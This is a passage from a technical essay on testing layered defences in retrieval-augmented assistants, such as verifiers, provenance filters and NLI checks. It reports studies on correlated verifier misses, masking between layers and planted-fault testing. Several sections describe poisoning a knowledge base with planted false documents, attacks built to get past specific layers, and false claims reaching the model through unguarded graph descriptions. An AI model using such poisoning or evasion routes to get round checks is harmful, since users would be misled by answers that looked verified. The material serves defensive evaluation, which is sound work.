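- If each pair shares a different 10, no draft gets past all three.

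If the layers were independent, each pair would share 9 misses, so both sets look almost independent when their layers are compared two at a time. From multiplying the miss rates, we would expect 2.7% of bad drafts to get through either set, but one set lets through 10% and the other lets through none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. No method of choosing among these models' answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on the 330 problems. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models were answering questions rather than checking drafts, but shared failures limit a set of verifiers in the same way. To find that limit, a team has to count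 the bad drafts that all the layers accept.

### Choosing layers that fail on different drafts

Adding one independent gate can stop more wrong drafts than adding several similar ones. In Han's main example, two similar gates let through 77 of the 500 wrong drafts. A third similar gate would reduce that to 48, while an independent gate with the same 30% false acceptance rate would reduce it to 23, slightly fewer than five similar gates let through. If each gate rejects 5% of good drafts, the three-gate system also keeps 86% of them, compared with 77% for the five-gate system.

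An independent gate can be less accurate than the others and still add more protection than another similar gate. A third similar gate accepts 62% of the wrong drafts that reach it, so an independent gate that accepts half of them would stop more errors. A simple date check can therefore be more useful than another sophisticated verifier.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on mixing models. It studied 900 review sessions, using 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces, which were code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The reviewer was either the same model or a model from another company. Claude did some of its reviews in the session that had produced the work and others in a new session.

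In the main comparison, one review by Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review of the same kind raised the total to 64, or 42.7%. Adding a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85, or 56.7%. The two models still missed the same errors more often than chance would predict, since independent reviews with the same individual results would have found about 96.

The study doesn't show that the gain came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 was also a stronger reviewer, finding 64 errors by itself. On the 29 items that allowed a fair comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A smaller model from another company scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

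The size of the gain is also uncertain. The comparison used the best of Claude's three new-session runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. A program matched findings to planted errors mainly by line numbers and Korean keywords, and might have missed valid findings in Claude's English reviews. For both models, only about 30% of the reported problems matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody planted, but a system that blocked an answer whenever either reviewer objected could lose many good answers.

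No study here compares every way of making layers different, so the ranking below is a judgment based on which shared causes of failure each change can remove.

| Rank | What changes | In the stair case | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evidence | Look up the current official text, using the application date | A wrong application date |
| 2 | The method | Have code compare the figure, stair type and edition | Errors in the data that the code reads |
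| 3 | The model | Have another company's model check the draft against the same passages | An outdated passage, or a question that is hard for both models |
| 4 | The call | Run the same verifier again | Most errors that fooled it the first time |

Checking against other evidence comes first because no other change can expose an error in the passages themselves. That evidence must come from a separate source. Suppose the software that prepares the documents misreads "1100" as "1000" in paragraph 3.63. The search, drafting model, verifier and validator would all use the wrong figure, and a second search of the same index would return it again. Comparing the figure with the original page would reveal the error.

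A different method can help even when the model and the evidence stay the same. Jin and colleagues had their models identify a small visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. A fresh session then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The stair assistant could use a similar check by asking a fresh session, without showing it the draft, whether the width given in a passage is measured between walls or between handrails. A check written in code differs even more from a language model, because its result doesn't depend on how plausible a figure sounds.

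Han recommends changing the model family as well as the type of input and the source of evidence. Kohli's results suggest that changing the family alone may do little to reduce the overlap in errors. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most closely correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Using a different model to check a draft is still sensible because models readily accept their own mistakes. But the team should choose it for its performance on the drafts that the first verifier wrongly accepted, because a model with a high average score could be catching the same errors as the first.

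Another call to the same model is the weakest option, though it can catch occasional slips, as Claude's second review did in Song's study. Rewording the prompt or adding some randomness for all nine judges left Kohli's correlation almost unchanged, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. A team that does repeat a call should start a new session. When Claude reviewed its work a second time in the conversation that had produced it, Song's study found that it caught 23% of the errors, compared with 28% for a single review in that conversation, and a smaller share of its reports were correct.

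## How one layer can hide another layer's failure

When two layers miss the same bad draft, it is released, and a team that labels enough released answers can find it. Masking, in which one layer's action keeps another layer's failure from showing in the results, is harder to detect. Suppose someone removes the outdated trade article from the stair assistant's corpus, and a week later the edition check stops working. Every answer about stairs is still correct, so the fault goes unnoticed until another outdated document arrives.

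### An experiment with every combination of layers

He provides the most direct evidence, from a building regulations assistant with three layers:

- The provenance filter drops retrieved chunks that come from unlisted or altered files.
- The graph check compares numerical claims in the knowledge graph with a table of 145 values from the official text, and removes claims that contradict it.
- The NLI check compares each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cites. Unless the evidence supports every sentence and contradicts none, the system replaces the answer with advice to consult the original text.

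The benchmark has 150 questions about the UK Approved Documents. Seventy-two were tested with planted false documents that contradicted the official text on when a provision applies, and the other 78 had no planted documents. The assistant answered every question three times under each of the eight combinations of layers. An attack counted as successful only if the answer included the planted value, left out every correct value and wasn't a refusal.

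Both accuracy columns in the table count refusals as wrong. The other results imply the last clean figure.

| Layers in use | Attack success | Refusals, poisoned questions | Accuracy, poisoned questions | Accuracy, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| NLI | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
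| Provenance and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Provenance and NLI | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph and NLI | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | About 23% |

The provenance filter alone cut attack success from 15.7% to 2.3% and doubled accuracy on poisoned questions without refusing any of them. Adding the NLI check cut attack success to zero, but the pair refused 76.9% of poisoned questions and answered only 32.1% of clean ones correctly. Attack success doesn't reflect these failures, and neither does accuracy among answered questions, which on poisoned questions was 84.0% for the pair and 85.6% for the filter alone.

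The value of the NLI check also depends on whether the filter is on. Without the filter, adding the check removed 240 correct answers and 91 wrong or incomplete ones, out of 450. If abstaining has no penalty, adding the check is worthwhile when L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 2.6. With the filter on, adding it removed 284 correct answers and only 30 wrong or incomplete ones, so L would have to be above about 9.5.

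These figures come from a master's thesis that tested one system with one answering model, and its author also wrote the questions. But he registered the hypotheses before the first attack and ran the eight-way comparison twice more after correcting faults in the layers, with similar results. The refusal rates are least likely to apply elsewhere because LightRAG cites whole files, so the NLI model compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks and often failed to confirm it. A verifier that received the exact passage would probably refuse far less often. The filter's small effect on clean accuracy also depends on its settings, since a variant that looked for suspicious chunks differently lost 32 points.

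### Why a layer has no fixed contribution

The provenance filter alone added 43.5 points of accuracy on poisoned questions, but it added only 14.8 points when combined with the NLI check and 9.7 when combined with both other layers. No answer cited a planted chunk in any combination that included the filter, so the filter itself worked equally well each time. The NLI check then withheld most of the correct answers the filter had made possible, which hid most of the filter's benefit.

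The graph check changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. This is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs, because the undefended system's accuracy ranged from 38.9% to 47.2% across its three runs. The check covered only about half the questions, and it looked for wrong numbers, whereas the planted text mostly made false claims about when a provision applies.

Many teams measure layers by removing them one at a time from the full system. In this experiment, a layer's apparent contribution would depend on the order of removal. Removing the provenance filter first lowers accuracy on poisoned questions from 16.7% to 6.9%, so the filter appears to add about 10 points. Removing it after the other two layers lowers accuracy from 85.6% to 42.1%, so it appears to add more than 43 points.

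In *Melo*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) removed layers in a single fixed order. Melo is a music recommendation agent that can misread a request, for example by taking "Africa" to mean the continent instead of the song by Toto. One layer looks up each possible meaning in the music catalogue, another gives the model prompt rules for weighing the results, and the last is a set of coded guards against recurring mistakes.

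| Layers in use | Misidentified requests |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4% |
| Catalogue lookup | 13.4% |
| Lookup and prompt rules | 10.8% |
| Lookup, rules and guards | 9.6% |

The total reduction of 7.8 points is reasonably clear, but each layer's share of it isn't. The prompt rules would have little to apply to if the lookup were off, and the guards might catch more mistakes if the rules were off. The guards' apparent contribution of 1.2 points is also smaller than the standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs of the full system. The researchers excluded queries for which the catalogue lookup was intermittently unavailable, so the experiment doesn't show how well the other layers work when the lookup fails.

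### Five forms of masking

The table gives an example of each form from the stair assistant.

| What hides the failure | In the stair case | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The verifier rejects nearly every draft, good or bad | Very few wrong answers |
| An early filter | The filter removes every outdated article, so the verifier never has to judge one | A verifier with no recorded misses |
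| A correct answer from elsewhere | The search misses paragraph 3.63, but the model remembers 1100 mm | A correct answer |
| False or distracting evidence | The verifier checks "900 mm" against the trade article | A confident pass |
| Retries | The first search fails more and more often, but the second usually works | A steady success rate |

### Refusals that look like detection

In He's main comparison, the NLI check withheld answers only when it couldn't confirm a sentence, and it never found a contradiction. It therefore stopped attacks without identifying any false statements, and with all three layers on, it also withheld 73% of the answers to clean questions.

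On poisoned questions, the undefended system gave 34 answers in which the attack succeeded and 91 correct answers. Refusing 72.2% of questions at random would leave about 9 of the successful attacks and 25 of the correct answers. The NLI check alone refused the same share and left 10 successful attacks and 10 correct answers. Its attack success rate was low, but no better than random refusal would produce, and it kept fewer correct answers. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the check could distinguish true values from planted ones.

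Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in AI agents, which can add abilities by installing "skills" (packages of instructions) and sometimes recommend skills that don't exist. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, they tested two safeguards on four small and medium-sized open models. For the first, they retrieved ten real skills and told the model to choose only from those. For the second, they asked the model to review its recommendations and remove any name it couldn't verify.

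| Safeguards | Recommended names that don't exist | Requests with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 73.9% |
| Review only | 33.2% | 87.4% |
| Retrieval only | 3.2% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval and review | 2.7% | 79.4% |

Retrieval made the models invent fewer names and also answer more often. Adding the review lowered the share of invented names by only half a percentage point, while the share of requests that received a recommendation fell from 32.0% to 20.6%. Some of the additional abstentions may have been correct, because many requests came from developer forums and had no matching skill.

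Another test by Yuan and colleagues suggests why the review added so little. They asked each of seven models whether particular skills existed, using a mix of real names and names that model had invented. The models rejected about 91% of the invented names but also 90% of the real ones. Their balanced accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing.

A count of errors can also be misleading when a system often declines to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 2,982 different skill names when queried directly, but only 81 when it ran inside the coding agent Claude Code. Most of that drop occurred because the agent gave no recommendation for 90.9% of requests. Of the names it did recommend, 34.6% were invented, compared with 49.4% for the model alone.

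### Filters that leave later layers untested

He also designed three versions of the attack, each meant to get past a different layer. With all three layers on, no version succeeded in most of its attempts on any question. This doesn't show that the whole defence is robust, because the later layers never received the passages designed to fool them. The provenance filter had already removed every planted chunk because its file wasn't on the approved list.

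He then repeated the test with only the NLI check on. The check let through only about 2% of answers under the ordinary attack used for comparison, and with so many refusals, even a much stronger attack might not have produced a measurable difference. After both experiments, it was still unclear whether the NLI check could recognise false content.

The same ambiguity arises in ordinary use. If the stair assistant's verifier rejects only 1% of drafts, that rate alone doesn't show whether the earlier layers are supplying good evidence or the verifier is passing drafts regardless of quality.

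The filter's success also made it easier to overlook a route around it. With only the filter on, five of the 216 answers to poisoned questions still repeated the planted value. None of the five cited a planted chunk, and none of the 450 answers from a clean copy of the index repeated the value. For two questions where this happened in a later run, He captured everything the model received. In all six captures, the false claim appeared in the graph's descriptions of entities and relations but not in the chunks.

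The provenance filter inspected only chunks, the graph check only numerical relations, and the NLI check only cited evidence, so no layer inspected the descriptions. The measure of how much planted text reached the model also counted only chunks, so it was zero whenever the filter was on.

This gap also hid a flaw in the filter. He added a genuine amendment to the corpus and wrote 20 questions whose answers depended on it.

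| Amendment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not in the corpus | 3 of 20 |
| In the corpus and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |
| In the corpus but not on the list | 17 of 20 |

The filter wrongly blocked the chunks of a genuine amendment that had been left off the list, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the unguarded graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions that He could check. As a result, the omission looks harmless in these results. If a team closed that route without registering the amendment, accuracy on these questions might fall towards 3 out of 20, and the team could easily blame the repair.

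### Correct answers that hide a failed search

Models often answer correctly from insufficient context, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. In the amendment test, the assistant gave three correct answers when the amendment wasn't in the corpus. It may have remembered the new rule, inferred the answer from older text or guessed. A test that scored only the answers would count all three as successes.

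This kind of masking is most dangerous when facts change. Suppose the stair assistant's search stopped returning Approved Document B in August 2026. The model could keep giving the old width from memory, and the answer would be right for applications made that month. After the amendment took effect on 30 September, the same answer would be wrong for new applications. Because the errors would start when the rule changed, weeks after the search failed, the team might look for the cause in the wrong place.

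A correct value can also hide a wrong source. In one of He's tests without planted text, the assistant attributed a limit of 7.5 m to the 2019 edition instead of the 2026 table that replaces it. Both give 7.5 m, so a check of the number alone would pass the answer. The mistake would matter once a later edition changed the number.

Scoring methods can also hide failures. In a separate experiment, He planted false notices announcing that an amendment had changed one of three values. All 18 answers repeated the false value as current, yet the automatic scorer marked 10 of them correct and recorded no successful attacks. A typical answer gave the real stair width of 800 mm, then said an amendment had replaced it with 900 mm. The scorer found the required 800 mm and passed the answer, although a reader would probably have used 900 mm.

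A layer can also turn an obvious error into one that is harder to spot. With retrieval, the two strongest models tested by Yuan and colleagues invented fewer than 1% of the names they recommended. But on requests written from the descriptions of real skills, they named the right skill less often, with one model falling from 16.5% to 10.0% and the other from 20.7% to 16.0%. When the right skill is missing from the ten that the search returns, a model restricted to that list can only recommend a wrong one or nothing. A lookup that catches invented names would still pass a real skill that does the wrong job. Similarly, if a rule required the stair assistant to cite an existing paragraph, it could cite one about a different stair.

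### Checks misled by the text they read

False passages can make a verifier more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among answers that passed the NLI check, AUROC was 0.58 with the provenance filter on and 0.21 with it off. With the filter off, a wrong answer outranked a correct one about 79% of the time.

The NLI model worked as designed. With the filter off, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed cited a planted passage that did support the answer. The model's average confidence was 0.74 for these answers and 0.64 for correct ones. Among answers that cited no planted passage, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.81. A team that tested the model only on evidence without planted passages would therefore conclude that its confidence was a useful guide to correctness, and would not learn that a failure in the source checks could give wrong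 answers higher confidence than correct ones.

The answering model's own confidence had the same weakness. In another experiment with planted documents, He asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. On the clean index, 91.4% of answers with the top rating were correct. On the poisoned index, 61.6% were correct, and for the questions that the planted text targeted, 11.9% were. A confidence threshold calibrated on clean questions would have released most of these wrong answers.

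Even accurate, harmless passages can change a later check's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails, which are models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, on the same harmful questions with and without ordinary Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on the questions and 8.4% of verdicts on the answers. About 72% of the changed verdicts on questions had been correct before, and so had 64% of the changed verdicts on answers in a hand-labelled sample.

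A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved text usually reduced the number of changed verdicts. But for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the remaining changes to verdicts on questions were for the worse.

On harmless questions, by contrast, most of the changes were improvements. The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe", which reduces false alarms but increases misses. So after adding retrieval, a team might notice fewer complaints about blocked questions and conclude that its guardrail had improved. These guardrails check for danger, not factual support, so the rates don't apply to a RAG verifier. But the experiment shows that a check tested without retrieved passages may behave differently once it receives them.

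### Retries that hide a growing fault

When Melo's first search finds too few suitable songs, it identifies a likely cause, revises the search and retries up to twice. In tests on 298 mostly difficult requests, it retried in 5.8% of sessions, and the system counted 59.1% of those as recoveries.

Some of these recoveries had dropped part of the request. In one session, a search for slow 1960s rock in Mongolian by female singers found nothing. The retry dropped the decade, language, tempo and female singers, and returned 20 tracks of Mongolian-flavoured rock. Wang and colleagues reviewed the recovered sessions by hand and found that 77% had kept the core of the request, so the true recovery rate was about 46%. Those rates are based on only about 50 sessions with retries.

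Wang and colleagues argue that a playlist on roughly the right theme is more useful than an empty one. That is reasonable for music but would be a bad rule for building regulations. If the stair assistant's search found nothing and it retried without the term "common stair", it could return a width for a stair inside a dwelling, and its logs would record a successful retry.

An average over all requests can hide how much retries help some of them. Melo returned an average of 18.45 songs per request with retries on and 18.24 with them off, although retries added an average of 17.5 songs to the playlists they improved.

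The tests didn't follow Melo over time, so they don't show whether retries concealed a growing fault, but an example shows how they could. Suppose the stair assistant's first search misses the right paragraph for 4% of questions, and a retry finds it 90% of the time. Users then encounter a failed search on 0.4% of questions. If an indexing fault raises the first-search failure rate to 12%, the rate users encounter rises to only 1.2%. In a monthly sample of 250 questions, final failures would rise from about one to three, which could easily be chance, while first-search failures would rise from 10 to 30. If the same fault later affected retries too, users could suddenly face a failure rate of up to 12%.

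### Latent failures

Safety researchers described faults of this kind long before RAG existed. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures, which have an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, which can lie dormant until something else exposes them. Operators usually commit the active failures, while the latent ones tend to come from designers, managers and maintenance staff, whose decisions may precede an accident by years. Investigators found 387 root causes in 180 significant events at nuclear plants, and operators had initiated only about 8% of those causes.

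Layered defences make latent failures less harmful but harder to find. Reason argued that such defences protect a system well against single failures, but also make it opaque to the people who run it. The stair assistant's broken edition check is a latent failure. It does no damage while the corpus contains only current documents, but the next outdated article added will expose it.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how several defences can weaken at once. He argued that disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge happened because competition and pressure to cut costs had gradually moved the organisations closer to an accident, not because independent failures happened to coincide. At Zeebrugge, people responsible for ship design, cargo, passengers and scheduling each made decisions that seemed sensible within their own departments.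 None of them could judge the state of all the defences, because each defence depended on decisions made in other departments.

Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of that paper, connects this drift to redundancy. When several defences protect against the same accident, breaking one rule has no visible effect, so people get no warning that protection has weakened.

The same could happen to the stair assistant without anyone making an obviously bad decision. The document team might register amendments more slowly because answers remain correct. Another team might loosen the verifier because it rejects few drafts, and a third might allow more retries because users dislike refusals. Each change could pass its own test because the other layers were still compensating. Estimates that treat each layer's error rate as fixed would not account for this, since the rates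 would be rising together.

Reason warned that the idea of latent failures would have little value if investigators could identify them only after an accident. A ferry company can't safely sail without its defences to learn which ones still work, but the team behind the stair assistant can turn off one layer at a time on a test copy and count the errors that appear.

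## Testing the layers together and watching them in use

Removing one layer at a time can give misleading results, so a better test is to plant known faults, run the system with every combination of layers, and record what each layer would have done with every draft. Testers can later reuse the same faults to check the live system regularly.

### Building the test set

The table shows how to plant six faults in a test copy of the stair assistant, and which response to count as correct.

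| Fault | How to plant it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing passage | Remove paragraph 3.63 from the index | Decline to give a width |
| Misleading passage | Change 1100 mm to 1000 mm in the indexed paragraph | Reject the altered text and decline |
| Outdated passage | Replace paragraph 3.63 with the old trade article | Decline, or find the current text elsewhere |
| Near-identical record | Add the file of a 12-metre block called Harbour Court next to the one for Harbour House | Use the height of Harbour House |
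| False citation | Change the draft's citation to a paragraph about fire doors | Stop or correct the answer |
| Retriever outage | Make the search return an error | Report that the search failed |
| None (clean question) | Leave everything intact | Give 1100 mm and cite paragraph 3.63 |

To isolate the effect of each fault, the team should ask the same questions under as many of these conditions as possible, as Setiawan did with four kinds of passages. The set also needs many clean questions to reveal needless refusals.

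Planting a fault doesn't guarantee that anything will go wrong. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, altered the calls between the parts of five open-source RAG systems while they were running, so that later stages reacted as they would to a real fault. Only 345 of 634 attempts produced a fault at the intended stage, according to language-model judges that weren't told where the changes were. In the final set of 480 runs, cutting the search query in half or misspelling a key name always produced a fault, but surrounding the evidence with passages about similar subjects did so in only 33 of 150 runs.

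The team should first run each faulty question with all layers off, then measure the verifier only on the drafts that turn out bad. Otherwise the verifier could be credited with catching faults that the answering model would have ignored anyway. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. In one experiment, an attack tried to reconstruct clinical notes from their stored vectors. Its output scored just 0.009 on a 0-to-1 scale of textual overlap even on the unprotected system, so a low score on the protected system was no evidence that the defence worked.

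Planted faults can also be easier to detect than natural ones. Naveed and colleagues compared their fault-finding tool, RAGLog, with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. On planted faults, all three had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.84. On natural faults, which the tested systems produced on their own, RAGLog scored 0.73 and the agents 0.58 and 0.52. Testers should therefore include real errors from the system's own logs and report results for the two kinds separately.

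### Running every combination

Another team could repeat the test by following these steps:

1. Fix the questions, correct answers, thresholds and scoring rules before the first run.
2. Run every question with all layers off and confirm that the planted faults take effect.
3. Run every on-off combination of layers at least three times, without restarting or updating the system in between.
4. Have every layer record its verdict on each draft, even if an earlier layer has already stopped the answer.
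5. Have people or a separate model score the answers without knowing which layers were on.

Three layers can be switched on or off in 8 combinations, and five layers in 32. In He's experiment, testing three layers took 3,600 answers. Recording every verdict can reduce the number of runs needed. If a verifier only passes or stops drafts, the team can calculate from its recorded verdicts what would have happened without it. A layer that removes passages or rewrites text changes what later layers receive, so the team has to run the system both with and without it. A system with two passage filters and three pass-or-stop checks would need 4 sets of runs to cover all 32 combinations. This shortcut doesn't work if stopping a draft triggers a retry, because the retry produces a new draft.

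Restarts alone can change the results. In He's system, 8 of 72 questions had a different outcome after a restart, which is more than the smallest improvement the experiment could detect.

The model can also change without the team knowing. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran five safety checks for AI agents on the same 1,119 proposed actions. For one of the models, the provider used a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the response field naming the version, so a team should log that field for every call.

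The scoring rules must specify how to count a draft that a layer refers to a person. In Yang's study, changing whether referrals counted as catches or misses reversed five conclusions. The automatic scorer also needs checking. Yang compared it with a judge model from another company, and the two agreed on 50 of 58 explanatory answers.

### Measuring the overlap between two layers

Suppose the test produces 1,000 faulty drafts, and layers A and B each check all of them. A catches 700 and B catches 600, 550 of which A also catches.

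| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 550 | 150 | 700 |
| A misses | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 drafts that should be caught, one layer misses 30% and the other misses 40%. Together they catch 750, so 250 escape. A team that multiplied the two miss rates would expect only 120 to escape, less than half the real number, because that calculation assumes the layers' errors are independent.

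B can catch 60% of all the faulty drafts, but ordinary logs would show a lower rate if A ran first and B judged only what A passed. B would then receive 300 faulty drafts and stop 50, a catch rate of 17%. As in Han's model, the drafts that get past one check tend to be harder for the next to catch.

The 17% measures what B adds while A is working, and the 60% measures how much protection would remain if A failed. If A failed, 400 of the 1,000 faulty drafts would escape, compared with all 1,000 if the team had removed B because of its poor record in the logs.

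A layer's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it would add to the other layers. Yang found that extra rules cut the miss rate of a rule-based check by a fifth. But the extra rules added nothing when the check was combined with any three of the four judge models, because those models already stopped every additional case the rules caught.

The team also needs results on good drafts to decide whether B is worth using despite its false rejections. Suppose 10% of drafts in live use are bad, so 10,000 drafts include 1,000 bad ones like those in the test and 9,000 good ones. A passes 8,700 of the good drafts, and B rejects 1% of those, or 87. Adding B then stops 50 more bad drafts but loses 87 good ones. If abstaining has no penalty, B is worth using when L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above about 1.7. If each abstention loses half a point, L must be above about 3.1.

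This result depends heavily on the share of drafts that are bad, which is far higher in a test set than in live traffic. If only 2% of live drafts were bad, B would stop 10 more bad drafts and lose about 95 good ones, so L would have to exceed about 9.5. The team can take the catch rates from the planted faults and the false rejection rates from the clean questions, but it should estimate the share of bad drafts by reviewing live ones.

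B also acts as a backup when A fails, which lowers the required penalty. Suppose A is broken 5% of the time without anyone noticing. B then stops an average of about 78 additional bad drafts per 10,000 instead of 50, and with 10% of drafts bad and no penalty for abstaining, L only has to be above about 1.1. At 2 cents per draft, running B on the 9,000 drafts that A passes would cost $180, or $3.60 for each of the 50 additional bad drafts stopped.

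### Reporting the results together

For each combination of layers, the team should report the share of wrong answers, refusals by cause, delay, cost, and accuracy on clean questions with refusals counted as wrong. The experiment by He shows why these should be reported together, since several combinations had few wrong answers mainly because they refused most questions.

How to fix a refusal depends on its cause. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* describes checking, after each system failure, whether the retrieved text contained the answer. In pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals even though the answer was in the retrieved text, so a better search wouldn't have prevented them. For the stair assistant, the log could record whether each refusal came from a failed search, insufficient passages, conflicting passages, the model's own decision to refuse, a rejection by the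 verifier or a broken validation rule.

*The RAT* (2026), which presents a statistical model for evaluating RAG systems, separates abstentions after a successful search from those after a failed one. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 abstained much more often when the search had failed, while Apertus's abstention rate differed much less between the two cases, a contrast that overall accuracy can hide.

Splitting the results also requires enough questions in each group. *Beyond Component Strength* (2025), a study of a RAG system with several cooperating models, reports separate abstention rates for ordinary answerable questions and edge cases, along with hallucinations and delay. But it tests only 15 ordinary questions and 10 edge cases, so a single refusal changes the abstention rate by about 7 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second.

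In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, a paper on financial applications, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) warn that averages can hide rare but serious failures. They recommend reporting results by category and describing the worst cases. If 5% of the test questions involve near-identical records, the assistant could get every one of those questions wrong and still score 95% overall.

Averages can hide long delays in the same way. In a load test of *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework of checks for AI agents, at least 90% of checks met the 100-millisecond target at every load tested, but the slowest 1% missed it at 30 requests per second. A RAG system that retries failed searches could similarly make a few users wait much longer than the rest.

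### How many faults to test

If a layer misses 1% of faults, the chance that it catches n independent faults in a row is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. If a layer catches all 299 planted faults, we can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. If it misses any, the test needs more faults to support the same conclusion.

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
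|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers apply to each kind of fault separately. If a set of 300 contains 50 faults of each kind and the layer catches them all, the team can conclude only that the layer's miss rate for each kind is below about 6%. That result applies only to faults similar to those in the test.

Faults found by asking the same question three times aren't independent. For the main tests, He counted the majority result of each question's three runs as one observation. When estimating uncertainty, He also grouped questions that relied on the same provision, so the 150 questions formed 125 groups. Likewise, 299 questions about one outdated article would give much weaker evidence than 299 questions about different articles.

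Comparing two combinations of layers can take fewer questions, because each question serves as its own control. The team counts only the questions whose outcome differs between the two. With all three layers on, He found that the attack stopped succeeding on 11 questions and newly succeeded on none. If the layers had no effect, each of the 11 would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the chance of all 11 improving would be 0.5^11, or about 0.05%. With the 72 poisoned questions, the smallest gain He could distinguish from chance was five questions, or 7 percentage points.

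### Checking the layers in live use

After release, the team should keep testing each layer with planted faults. It should do this on a test copy of the system, so that no user receives a false answer, and send each fault to the layer it is meant to test, bypassing any earlier filters.

A small weekly test is enough to catch a complete breakdown. Suppose the verifier normally catches 90% of a certain kind of fault. The team sends it 20 fresh examples each week and investigates if it catches 14 or fewer. A verifier still catching 90% would trigger a false alarm about once in 88 weeks. If its catch rate fell to 70%, each weekly test would have a 58% chance of revealing the problem, and three tests together would have a 93% chance. Smaller declines would take longer to detect or require more examples.

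Alarms on abstentions should track each cause separately, because the total can stay the same while the causes change. Suppose the stair assistant declines 20% of questions. If refusals for insufficient passages fall from 12% to 4% while verifier rejections rise from 5% to 13%, the total stays at 20%, but the sufficiency check may have stopped working. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted documents can also provoke refusals, so a sudden rise in refusals on one topic is a reason to inspect recently added files.

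*Persona Guardrail* points out that the share of requests a check blocks is not an error rate, and neither is the rate at which a new version, running silently alongside the active rules, disagrees with them. Both rates can show the team where to look. Agreement with the active rules doesn't show that a decision was right, so someone has to judge a sample of cases to find out how often the decisions are correct.

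The sample should include refusals as well as answers. Suppose the assistant answers 4,000 questions in a month and declines 1,000. Reviewers check 200 random answers and find 10 bad ones, then check 100 random refusals and find 30 needless ones. This suggests about 200 bad answers and 300 needless refusals that month, so a team that reviewed only answers would miss the more common failure. These are rough estimates, since the true number of bad answers could be from about 100 to 360.

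Automatic monitoring can help choose additional cases for review. Naveed and colleagues report that RAGLog examines each run's logs in about five seconds, for about half a cent, without needing the correct answer. Of their 1,500 test runs without planted faults, 551 had a fault in at least one stage. In 202 of those, the final answer was still correct, so checking only the answers would have missed the faults.

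RAGLog flagged 84% of the faulty runs but also 13.6% of the runs without faults. At these rates, if only 5% of a system's runs had a fault, about three quarters of RAGLog's warnings would be false. It is therefore better suited to selecting runs for people to examine than to blocking answers. Language models assigned the fault labels, so the measured rates include some of their mistakes.

Changes to the system require a larger test. Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a new language model, embedding model, retriever, prompt or guardrail as a controlled change. Before release, the team reruns questions the system previously handled correctly, its known failures, and its most dangerous cases. If the results or confidence scores have shifted, the team should choose the thresholds again using newly labelled answers.

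The team can run the weekly tests on the current index and schedule a full test before any change in the rules, such as the September 2026 amendment. Retuning after every new document would be impractical for a corpus that changes daily.

### What working systems report

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government service that answers questions from official guidance, is a well-documented example. According to *DSIT*, the Government Digital Service's official record of the service, the designers remove pages likely to contain personal data before building the index. The system also rejects questions that include details such as phone numbers, and another model call checks each answer before release. The database keeps questions, answers and individual model responses for 12 months so the team can examine failures.

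The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes three kinds of evaluation. The team runs automated tests on individual parts and the whole system, experts review conversation logs, and live monitoring flags possible problems for people to check.

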